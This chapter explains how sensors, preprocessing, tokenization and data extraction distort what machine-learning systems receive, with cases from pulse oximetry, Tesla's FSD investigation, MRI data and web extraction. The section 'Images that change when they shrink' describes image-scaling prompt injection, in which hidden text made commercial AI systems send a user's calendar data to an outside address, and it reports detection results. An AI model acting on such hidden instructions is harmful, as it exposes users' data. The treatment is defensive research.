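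Many car cameras combine a long and a short exposure for this reason. If the long one lasts 8 ms, the short one lasts 0.03 ms. Near the sun only the short exposure is usable, and it would miss the pulsing traffic light about 80% of the time. The short exposure copes better with bright light but is more likely to miss a pulsing lamp, so it is worth testing both conditions together by placing a pulsing lamp right beside a very bright one. Neither exposure removes the light that scatters inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen. This light lands on the dark parts of the image, where it lowers the contrast and adds noise.

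### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates how much of the haemoglobin in a patient's blood carries oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through a finger and measures how strongly each varies with the heartbeat:

R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light, so R rises as oxygen falls. The device converts R into a percentage using a curve its manufacturer derived from measurements on volunteers. Skin pigment does not pulse, so ideally it would cancel out of the ratio. But real LEDs emit a band of wavelengths, and pigment absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, which changes the mix of light that reaches the blood. Pigment also weakens the signal. These two effects may explain at least part of the error.

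Michael Sjoding and colleagues measured the consequences in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). They paired oximeter readings with the oxygen saturation of arterial blood taken within ten minutes, and collected 10,789 pairs from the University of Michigan's hospital. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96%, a range that seldom causes alarm, arterial saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In data from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The study used recorded race, a crude stand-in for skin colour, and doctors draw arterial blood mainly from very ill people, so these percentages may not hold for everyone who wears an oximeter.

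Specialists already knew of the problem, which was first reported nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, testing on diverse skin tones. Sleep Review reports that Johns Hopkins researchers studied the FDA's clearance summaries and found that only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. A summary can leave out a test that took place, so this is weak evidence about whether any one device was tested on diverse skin tones, but buyers often could not check.

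FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a nonbinding draft, proposes updated tests and labels, citing skin pigmentation as one reason. The FDA expects some devices already on sale to meet the new criteria without significant changes, and generally intends to review their new labels within 30 days if the manufacturer has the clinical data. Medical Brief reports that Michael Lipnick and other specialists welcome the draft but warn that it may cause unintended harm unless it is refined. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* notes that the draft also leaves out the wellness and sports devices that the agency does not review. Such consumer devices can be a convenient source of training data.

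A reading of 94% can be consistent with true values of both 94% and 87%. If the training labels come from arterial blood and the inputs include a measure of skin colour, a model can learn to correct the average error, but it cannot remove the remaining scatter among patients with the same reading and skin colour.

If the labels also come from oximeters, the model cannot learn to correct their errors, and its test score will not reveal the failure. A model that classifies every patient with a reading of 92 to 96% as having enough oxygen makes no mistakes when checked against oximeter labels, but when checked against the Michigan blood samples, it misses dangerously low oxygen more than three times as often in Black patients. Labels such as "the doctor gave oxygen" contain part of the same error, because doctors act on the readings. Better oximeters will not correct the old records either.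 A developer needs a test set of oximeter readings paired with blood samples, with each patient's skin colour and the model of each device recorded.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

An oximeter gives no sign that a reading is wrong, but a car's software could in principle detect that its images have become unreliable. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) does so. FSD steers and brakes while a driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It added a degradation detection system, which is meant to identify poor visibility and warn the driver.

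NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 because of four crash reports. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), two documents dated 18 March, closed that evaluation and opened an engineering analysis of an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The case is based on nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

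An image washed out by glare could show either an empty road or a stopped car, and software that relies on its prior will treat the road as empty. In June 2024, Tesla started work on an update to the detection system, but the company concluded that the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

Nobody has published how far FSD has driven in fog or glare, so the nine crashes cannot be converted into a crash rate. Nor has anyone published how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. The count may also be too low, since Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The agency is examining six more incidents.

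In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of the information needed to list its driving system's blind spots. The agency requests the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and a description of any poor visibility that the system cannot recognize. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

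A car's detection distance limits how fast it can safely travel. With a reaction time of one second and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 83 m to stop. If fog cuts the detection distance to 60 m, the car will still be going about 64 km/h when it hits a stationary vehicle. To stop in time, it would have to slow to 82 km/h before the vehicle comes into range, which it can do only if it detects that its sensor range has shrunk.

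Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon-counting eliminates the degradation from glare. The letter includes a request for a technical description of it. If the technique passes the sensor's raw counts to the network, it could preserve contrast that image processing would otherwise discard. It could not restore detail lost because pixels saturated or because fog scattered the light before it reached the lens.

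NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers from 12 August to 23 September. NHTSA has since announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. Outsiders may learn little from the answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla asked to keep an entire earlier response confidential, so no public version exists.

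### Cameras alone, or with lidar and radar

Waymo's driverless taxis combine cameras, which supply colour at high resolution, with lidar, which maps the surroundings in three dimensions, and radar, which measures speed directly. *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »* reports the view of Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, that camera-only systems reach their safety limits well before they are safe enough to drive with nobody at the wheel.

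| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Needs headlights or street lamps | Supplies its own light | No effect |
| Low sun | Can saturate | Little effect unless the sun shines straight in | No effect |
| Fog and dust | Lose contrast | Shorten its range and cause false echoes | Little effect |
| Colour of a traffic light | Records it | Does not record it | Does not record it |
| Distance | Software infers it | Measures it | Measures it |
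| Fine shape | Good | Good, but sparse far away | Poor in older units |

Radar works better in fog than cameras or lidar because its wavelength is longer. Fog droplets are typically a hundredth of a millimetre across. Visible light and lidar pulses have wavelengths of about a thousandth of a millimetre, so the droplets scatter both. Car radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 mm and passes through fog with little loss. Lidar would therefore help most at night and in glare, while radar would help in all three conditions in the Tesla investigation.

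Musk argues against radar on the grounds that a poor second sensor makes the whole system worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which he wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". Older car radars barely resolve height, so a bridge over the road can resemble a stopped lorry. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, it responds to the false alarms of both, and sudden braking on a motorway is itself dangerous. If it brakes only when both detect one, it fails to brake for any obstacle that either sensor misses. Cost matters too. *L'approche hétérodoxe d'Elon Musk en matière de robotaxis mise à l'épreuve* reports that Tesla promotes lower production costs for its Cybercab, a camera-only taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Cheaper cars could also bring whatever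 safety benefit the software has to more people.

Adding a second sensor cannot reduce the available information, since I(X; Y₁, Y₂) ≥ I(X; Y₁), and an ideal estimator would ignore a useless signal. Musk's claim can still be true of real software, which may weigh the two signals badly. (The section on systems with several kinds of input covers how networks learn to combine them.) His objection therefore applies to particular radars and particular programs. He conceded as much in the same messages, writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but argued that no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, replies that high-resolution imaging radar is now common.

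The camera-only side still has a narrower but reasonable argument that a car that reliably recognizes poor visibility can slow down or refuse to drive, as a careful person would, giving up some availability for safety. This depends on the car detecting when visibility is degraded, and NHTSA doubts that it does so reliably. An internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" may be relevant, but the title alone is not evidence, and the contents are not public. NHTSA has demanded more material about the document.

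Adding sensors may help little if they fail together, as two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen can. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01% of cases. Now suppose that half of each sensor's misses happen in dense fog, which blinds both. The joint miss rate is then just over 0.5%, about 50 times as high, although each sensor still misses only 1% of pedestrians. A fair comparison of sensor sets therefore needs the joint miss rate in each condition, measured from simultaneous recordings by all the sensors.

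### Exposing false signals

Unlike fog or glare, an attacker can adapt to a car's defences. Deliberate interference can be roughly divided into blinding a sensor with strong light or radio noise and feeding it a false scene, for instance with a picture, a projection or artificial echoes. Blinding resembles bad weather, so a good degradation detector should catch it. A false scene is harder to notice because each recording may look normal on its own.

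Real objects have to obey the same physics in every measurement, and software can test whether they do:

- Size and distance must agree. A half-size picture of an adult on a board looks as tall as a real adult twice as far away, but a pair of cameras will measure twice the disparity.
- Speed must match the change in distance. If a radar reports that an object is approaching at 20 m/s, the object should come 2 m closer in a tenth of a second.
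- Solid objects block what is behind them. If lidar returns from the wall behind an apparent pedestrian continue undisturbed, the pedestrian is probably a false echo.
- An echo must match the pulse that caused it. A lidar or radar that varies its pulses unpredictably can reject signals that do not fit the pattern.

These checks make an attack harder but not impossible. An attacker who controls several sensors at once can keep their signals consistent, and a dummy standing in the road passes every check because it is a real object. Scenes that no one has tampered with also fail sometimes, since mirrors and wet surfaces produce echoes from places where there is no object. If a car deleted every suspicious object, an attacker could make a real pedestrian disappear from its world model by disturbing one sensor. It is safer for the software to treat the object as possibly real and slow the car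 until another measurement shows whether it is.

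## Checking what preprocessing and data preparation remove or add

Software resizes and compresses a sensor's images and rescales their brightness before they reach the network. For language models, software extracts text from documents, filters it and cuts it into short pieces. By the data processing inequality, none of these steps can add information about the world, but each can lose some, and several add patterns that the world does not contain.

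Engineers can repeat a software step exactly, which makes it easier to test than a sensor. They can save two inputs that require different answers, such as a scanned invoice for 3.50 and an otherwise identical one for 350, before and after the step. If the outputs are identical, the step has erased the difference.

### Shrinking a page to 448 pixels

Some vision encoders accept only images of a fixed size, such as 448 by 448 pixels. Suppose software shrinks a scanned page from 4,000 pixels wide to 448. Each new pixel covers 4,000 / 448 = 8.93 old ones in each direction, so a pen stroke 6 pixels wide becomes 6 / 8.93 = 0.67 pixels wide. The resizing method determines what happens to such a stroke.

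A careful downscaling method averages all the old pixels that a new one covers. A black stroke that falls inside one new pixel makes it 67% dark, and a stroke that falls evenly across two makes each 34% dark. Two black strokes with a 6-pixel gap between them can become two neighbouring pixels, each about two thirds dark. A single grey stroke three times as wide would give the same result, so both belong to the feasible set of the small image.

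The fastest method copies one old pixel for each new one and discards the other 79 or so. An upright stroke contains a copied pixel 67% of the time and otherwise disappears completely. A decimal point 6 pixels square survives only if a copied pixel falls within both its width and its height, which has a probability of 0.67², or 45%, so the point in 3.50 disappears in the other 55% of positions.

Copying can also create patterns, an effect called aliasing. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) compares it to reconstructing the pattern on a moving ribbon by grabbing samples at intervals. If the pattern changes faster than the hand moves, the reconstruction looks completely different. Suppose a shaded box on the scanned page consists of thin lines that repeat every 10 pixels. Sampling every 8.93 pixels then produces broad stripes, 83 old pixels apart,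 that are not on the page. Each repetition of a pattern must span at least two new pixels, or about 18 old ones, to appear correctly. Averaging cannot preserve the finer lines, but it cuts the contrast of the false stripes to about 12%.

*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) explains that the averaging filter has to widen as the image shrinks, but not every library widens it. The resizing functions in PIL, TensorFlow and PyTorch turned the same 1,024-pixel portrait into different 299-pixel images, which produced different activations in the same network. Running a chart of increasingly fine lines through the function shows whether the filter widens, which a setting such as "bilinear" does not.

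### What online models receive

People who send images to an online model may not know that the service resizes them. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for users of its Claude models, gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Models with the lower of two resolution limits receive it at 924 by 1,307 because the full-size page would take up too many patches of 28 by 28 pixels, even though both sides are within the 1,568-pixel limit. Newer Claude models, which have higher limits, would receive a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels at 2,212 by 1,659, and the 6-pixel stroke would still be 3.3 pixels wide.

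In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) measured how much detail survives by printing random five-character codes in different sizes on plain grey images and recording the capital-letter height at which each model read correctly half the time.

| Model, at or near its default setting | Image 1,024 pixels wide | 4,096 pixels | 8,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 pixels | 6.5 | 12.0 |
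| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | between 4 and 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

OpenAI's service keeps large images at full size by default but rejects any that need more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the user at least knows that something is wrong. According to Anthropic, Claude's interface has an optional setting that rejects oversized images instead of silently resizing them, with an error message that gives the largest size that fits.

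Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photos. Sending each photo as an overview plus up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. They then examined the questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photo, where the detail had most likely been lost. In about half of these cases, models in both families replied that they could not tell. But the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48% of them, compared with 5 to 9% for the two Claude models. An agent that uses Claude can therefore send tiles only after an unsure reply, a rule that came within 1.4 points of the accuracy of always tiling. With Gemini, the same rule would miss many lost details.

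A model can score lower on a resized image even when resizing has not removed the information it needs. Tiles also raised Claude's scores on photos that the service had not shrunk, by 12.2 points for the smaller model and 5.3 for the larger. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) separated the possible causes by placing images on a larger white canvas, which changes the number and position of the patches but not the picture. Extending the canvas in both directions lowered accuracy by at most 10%. Extending it in one direction lowered accuracy by 5 to 18% despite adding fewer patches, so the unusual shape of the image did more harm than the extra blank space. Engineers can run the same test before attributing a lower score to resizing.

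### JPEG compression and brightness scaling

JPEG makes image files smaller by storing fine detail less precisely. The software separates brightness from colour and usually halves the colour resolution in each direction. It then describes each block of 8 by 8 values as a sum of 64 wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. With a step of 40, a fine pattern of strength 15 rounds to zero and disappears, while one of strength 25 comes back as 40. Strong compression therefore blurs texture and also adds ripples beside sharp edges and faint seams every 8 pixels. Halving the colour resolution spreads the colour of a one-pixel red lamp over four pixels. (Networks can learn to recognize such traces, a problem for the section on how data were made.)

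Subtracting the decompressed image from the original shows where compression changed it. The average difference over a whole photo is a poor guide, because a large, smooth sky can keep the average low even when a number plate is badly damaged. It is better to measure the difference inside the regions that decisions depend on.

A common way to scale brightness is to divide all the values in an image by a high percentile, so that most of them lie between 0 and 1. This preserves shapes but makes images that differ only in overall brightness identical. The scaling helps a system recognize a face at both noon and dusk, but it removes the evidence the system would need to judge how dark the street is. If the software also clips values above 1, detail in the brightest areas becomes uniform white. Dividing by the 98th percentile and clipping would do this to about 4,800 pixels of a 640 by 372 knee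 scan, enough to cover a small bright lesion. Reducing 12-bit values to 8 bits also loses detail, because it merges each group of 16 neighbouring levels into one.

### Running the same code in training and deployment

A network can adapt to a poor resizer if it trains with one, but it cannot adapt if engineers train it with one version of the preprocessing code and deploy it with another. This mismatch happens easily when they move a model from a research computer to a phone or a car. *SysNoise* (2023) lists the image decoder, the resizer and the colour conversion as places where the two versions commonly differ, and reports that changing the decoder alone lowers accuracy. Two correct decoders can produce different output from the same file because the JPEG standard does not require their output to match bit for bit, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*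 (2019) points out. The same paper calls the results "silent errors" because the program runs normally while some of its predictions are wrong.

Larger mismatches reduce accuracy more. Some libraries store colours in the order red, green, blue and others in reverse, and *ML-EXray* (2021) found that using the wrong order lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by 7 to 19%. In *MLModelScope* (2020), leaving out the step that crops an image to its centre changed accuracy by 1.45 to 7.5%.

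A preprocessing mismatch can look like a hardware fault. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) applied models trained on hospital ultrasound to images from a low-cost handheld probe. When the software squeezed each image directly into the required shape, the measured head circumference was wrong by 49.45 mm on average, and too small in every case, because a squashed head fits a smaller ellipse. With letterboxing, which adds blank borders to keep the proportions, the average error on the same images was 16.59 mm. A developer who tested only the first method would have blamed the probe for an error about three times too large. The probe did contribute to the error, since a 6.9-fold gap between the devices remained even with the best preprocessing.

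The way to catch such faults is to run the same files through both pipelines and compare the numbers that reach the network's first layer. Comparing only the final answers is weaker, since a small mismatch may change few of them. One artificial image can expose most of the usual faults:

| Fault | What happens to the test image |
|---|---|
| Colour order reversed | A red patch turns blue |
| Proportions changed | A circle becomes an ellipse |
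| Rotation ignored | An arrow points sideways |
| Crop missing or misplaced | Numbered marks along the border appear or vanish |
| Wrong brightness scale | A ramp from black to white starts or ends at the wrong value |
| Different resizer or decoder | Fine lines and coloured edges differ |

The comparison belongs in the automatic tests that run before every release, because a library update can change a function's output without changing the function's name. The section on calibration drift covers changes that reach a system already in use.

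### Public data that had already been processed

Training and test data can match each other perfectly and still differ from what the system will receive in use. In *Implicit data crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) showed how this made MRI reconstruction methods look better than they were. Developers of these methods need the raw spatial frequencies from a scanner, but few databases offer them, while many more offer finished images. Researchers therefore sometimes compute frequencies from finished images, delete most of the frequencies to imitate a fast scan, and test whether an algorithm can restore the picture.

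The scanner's software has already altered the images. Many scanners enlarge an image by surrounding the measured frequencies with zeros before computing it. Frequencies calculated from that image contain real measurements only in the centre, but the outer part is no longer zero, so the whole set looks like genuine data. Tests that simulate a fast scan discard some frequencies, usually keeping more of the centre than of the edges. With the common twofold enlargement, a test that kept 17% of all the frequencies kept 24 or 38% of the real ones, depending on how strongly it favoured the centre. This made the algorithm's task much easier than the stated 17% suggests.

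To measure the effect, Shimron and colleagues started with raw knee scans and processed them in controlled ways. They trained and tested three kinds of algorithm, one of them a neural network, on each version of the data, tuning each algorithm separately every time so that poor settings cannot explain the differences. Twofold enlargement reduced the measured error by 26 to 42%. Strong JPEG compression (quality 20) reduced it by 15 to 67%, although the pictures looked worse. The error fell because the reference image had been compressed the same way, so the algorithm no longer had to restore the lost detail. At JPEG's default quality, one network's error was 30% lower than without compression, though the two reconstructions looked alike.

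The advantage disappeared on real data. A network trained on enlarged scans performed 47% worse when given unenlarged ones, and some fine detail in the meniscus, a cartilage that surgeons often examine for tears, became barely visible. The experiments used simplified, single-coil images, and the 122 test images came from only seven people. The results show that the bias exists and can be large, but not how many published results it affects.

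One defence of the practice is that algorithms can be compared fairly if they all use the same processed data. Shimron and colleagues accept that such comparisons are sometimes useful, but object that researchers also compare absolute figures across papers, especially how much faster a scan can become. A team that reports modest speed-ups on raw data may then struggle to publish alongside one that reports a tenfold speed-up on processed data.

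Later work has mostly extended the finding rather than repeating it. In *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025) studied databases in which an algorithm has filled in missing frequencies using the scanner's several receiver coils. Earlier simulations had shown that this step also introduces a bias. Frenklak and colleagues derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error behind it. Tamir also worked on the original paper, so this is not an independent confirmation.

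Anyone who has to use processed images can look in the frequency data for the outline of the original measurements and crop to it. Shimron and colleagues also recommend reporting every known processing step and using simulations to estimate the remaining bias.

### Letters and digits inside tokens

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are frequent words or fragments, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) gives the example of "tokens", which is split into "token" and "s", so the model receives two numbers. It can easily tell that the word ends in s, because that letter has its own token, but the number for "token" doesn't show that it contains a k. The model has to learn that from text, for instance where people spell words out.

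Numbers cause a similar difficulty. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 12345 into 123 and 45, and 1234 into 123 and 4. The same token stands for 12,300 in the first number and 1,230 in the second, and the model has to infer which value applies from the length of the next token.

Tokenization usually loses no information, since the same list turns the numbers back into the original text. The invoices for 3.50 and 350 would pass the pair test. But tokenization changes how much a model must learn before it can use the information. *CharBench* (2025), a large set of questions about the letters in words, found average accuracies of 43.6% and 32.3% on some tasks across a range of leading models. For questions about a letter's position, accuracy was lower when the letter was in a longer token, as expected if tokens obscure spelling. For counting letters, how the word was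 split into tokens had little effect, and the length of the word and the number of letters to count mattered more.

Those figures predate today's leading models, which can also write a word out letter by letter before answering, or run a short program. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) tested the effect of hidden letters more directly by adding information about the letters to each token's representation. Accuracy improved by 14.8% on counting letters and by 5.9% on naming the letter at a given position. With or without this information, the model scored 0% on reversing a word and usually spelled it forwards, so hidden letters explain only part of the weakness. For serial numbers, drug names and sums, ordinary software is safer than a model that has to recall what its tokens contain.

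### How "vegetative electron microscopy" spread

Errors can enter text long before a tokenizer processes it. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory method but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two unrelated accidents. When two-column papers from the 1950s were digitized, the software read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in the left column to "electron microscopy" in the right. The phrase also appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy," which is a real method. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

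A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in 2022 and reported it on a forum where scientists discuss published papers, according to Retraction Watch (2025). Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 papers that contained it by April 2025. Springer Nature had retracted one, for several reasons. Elsevier at first defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and later issued a correction.

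Snoswell and colleagues gave language models fragments of the original papers to complete. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The team concluded that the models had most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This is plausible but unproven, because developers rarely disclose exactly what they train on. GPT-3 could have learned the phrase from the Iranian papers rather than the bad scan.

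Such an error is awkward to remove afterwards, because a filter that deletes every page containing the phrase would also delete the articles that explain why it is wrong. It is easier to catch during extraction, by comparing a sample of the extracted text with images of the pages. The sample should include columns, tables and footnotes. The comparison should cover word order as well as spelling, because a program that reads across two columns can get every character right and still put the words in the wrong order. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that average character and word error rates are of limited use in judging software that reads eighteenth-century print.

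### Web pages that never reach the model

Most of the text that language models learn from comes from web pages, and an extractor has to separate the content from menus, advertisements and layout code. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three popular extractors on the same pages from Common Crawl and then applied the same filters, including a classifier that kept only the highest-scoring 11% of pages. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor passed with more than one, so the choice of extractor determined whether the rest would be in the training data.

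Standard language tests hardly registered this. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 42.6, 41.9 and 41.2 on a broad set of tasks after training on the three versions, and differences of that size can arise by chance. Questions about tables gave a very different picture:

| Extractor used for pages with tables | Score on questions about tables |
|---|---|
| resiliparse | 11.9% |
| trafilatura | 3.7% |
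| jusText | 1.6% |

jusText generally deletes tables, and trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of their cells. Li and colleagues also found differences of up to 3.6 percentage points between extractors on a programming test. Combining the pages that survived filtering with any of the three extractors, with slightly looser filters for two of them, produced up to 71% more text without lowering scores on general tests. *AICC* (2025), which kept the filters constant and changed only the extractor, reports an average gain of 1.08 points from better extraction.

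Developers can check this step by counting tables, formulas, code blocks and languages before and after each filter, and by reading a random sample of the rejected pages. A general benchmark is the wrong check here. If a filter removes almost every table, the model's prior will give tables a low probability, and the model's weakness with them will look like a failure of reasoning.

### Images that change when they shrink

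Attackers can also exploit resizing. Some resizers depend on only a small share of the original pixels, so an attacker can arrange those pixels to make the small image show something that is not apparent in the large one. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) studied such attacks on image classifiers and developed a defence in *Adversarial Preprocessing*. If a model reads text and carries out tasks, the hidden content can be an instruction. In 2025, Trail of Bits used this method to make several commercial systems act on text that users could not see. In one case, the system sent a user's calendar data to an outside address. One of the affected products displayed the original image while the model received the reduced one.

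*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that images of this kind succeeded in 58.75% of attempts on average against four commercial models. Against agents that browse the web, only about 4% led to harmful behaviour, so a model that reads a hidden instruction often does not follow it. The paper's detector, which compares an image's content at different resolutions, cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% against attackers who had adapted to it. It did not reject any of the clean images in the test.

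Trail of Bits recommends avoiding resizing where possible and otherwise showing users exactly what the model receives. Users can also shrink an image to the service's limits before sending it, so that they have the same image the model processes. Anthropic suggests this for a different reason, to keep coordinates accurate. A preview protects users only if someone looks at it, and nobody checks the thousands of images an agent may open in a day. For agents, Trail of Bits considers it more important to prevent text inside an image from triggering a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

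### When discarding information is right

Every useful pipeline discards information. Halving an image's width and height cuts the number of patches to about a quarter, which saves time and money on every request. A language model learns very little from menus repeated on a million web pages. A company logo is still the same logo at half the size. Blurring a face in a traffic recording protects a passer-by's privacy without hiding the pedestrian from the car.

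A step that turns Y into Z costs the task nothing if the data processing inequality becomes an equality for T, the fact that the task depends on:

I(T; Z) = I(T; Y)

Engineers can approximate this with the pair test, using the hardest pairs they expect to encounter. Some loss may be worth accepting if the errors it causes are rare and minor, or if the system can go back for more detail. In Vohra and Xu's two-step zoom, for example, the model looks at the reduced photo, selects the region it needs and receives that region at full resolution. With the Gemini models, this method matched or beat tiling while using about 40% as much image data.

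The equation can mislead engineers who estimate its terms from training data that contain a spurious cue. In the pneumonia example from Geirhos and colleagues, a metal token identified the hospital. Cropping it out removes information about T in the training hospitals and lowers the test score there, but it also removes one cause of failure in new hospitals.

A loss that is harmless for one task may ruin the data for another. The processed MRI images in public databases work well for outlining organs, which is what many of them are for, but are misleading for testing reconstruction methods. If curators document each processing step and keep the originals, later users can start again from the raw data. When keeping all the originals costs too much, a random sample of them is enough to measure what the pipeline changed.

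## Testing whether the system relies on traces of how its data were made

Every sensor and processing step leaves traces in the data, such as noise patterns, faint seams in a JPEG image or the metal marker a technician places at the edge of an X-ray. Most are harmless, but a network can learn to use one as a shortcut.

### What turns a trace into a shortcut

A trace can mislead a network only if it helps to predict the label and the network can detect it. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) calls the first property utility, defined as the mutual information between the trace and the label. The second is detectability, or how well a classifier can infer the trace from the data. Developers can measure both before they train a diagnostic model.

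In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) measured the utility and detectability of attributes in a public collection of 25,331 skin images used to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. The year of the image and the height and width of the original file carried the highest risk, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities of about 0.87. The team had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, so a classifier could infer the original height only indirectly, probably because it correlates with a particular camera or clinic. Skin colour was moderately detectable (0.42) but had zero utility in this dataset. Tables of numbers contain traces too. In a set of intensive-care records, a missing temperature reading was one highly detectable attribute.

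The trace also has to be easier to learn than the real feature. Training adjusts a network in whatever way reduces its errors fastest. Once the network can predict most of the labels from the trace, few errors remain to push it towards a subtler sign of disease.

Identifying the device that made a scan can be much easier than diagnosing disease from it. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of 295 people from two devices of the same model, though not the same version. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After they corrected the known artefacts, a network still told the devices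 apart with an AUC of 1.0. With only a patch of tissue 3 mm wide, the AUC was 0.98. For the actual task, diagnosing narrowed leg arteries, it was only about 0.77.

### An AUC of 0.79 from the hospital alone

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays. At hospital A, 34% of the patients have a given disease, and at hospital B only 1% do. A classifier detects only which hospital an X-ray came from, and gives every X-ray from A a higher score than any from B.

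| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 340 | 660 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 990 |

There are 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. In 340 × 990 = 336,600 of these pairs, the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B, so the classifier ranks them correctly. In 10 × 660 = 6,600 pairs, it ranks them the wrong way round. In the other 234,300 pairs, both patients are from the same hospital and have equal scores, which counts as half right:

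AUC = (336,600 + ½ × 234,300) / 577,500 = 0.79

The classifier has no information about anyone's lungs. Computing the AUC separately for each hospital shows this, because all patients within a hospital have the same score and the AUC drops to 0.5. This check takes almost no work if the dataset records where each image came from.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found nearly these rates in real data. Their pneumonia detector is the one Geirhos and colleagues describe. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Part of that gap arose because Mount Sinai's labelling software counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. The NIH supplied more than twice as many of the test images, so most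 images without a pneumonia label came from the NIH, and sorting by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two. Within each hospital, its AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733, and in a third dataset, from Indiana, it was 0.815. To isolate the cause, the team assembled groups of 20,000 patients with the same overall pneumonia rate of 5% and varied only how many of the sick patients came from each hospital. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the AUC moved in the same directions for all four unbalanced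 groups.

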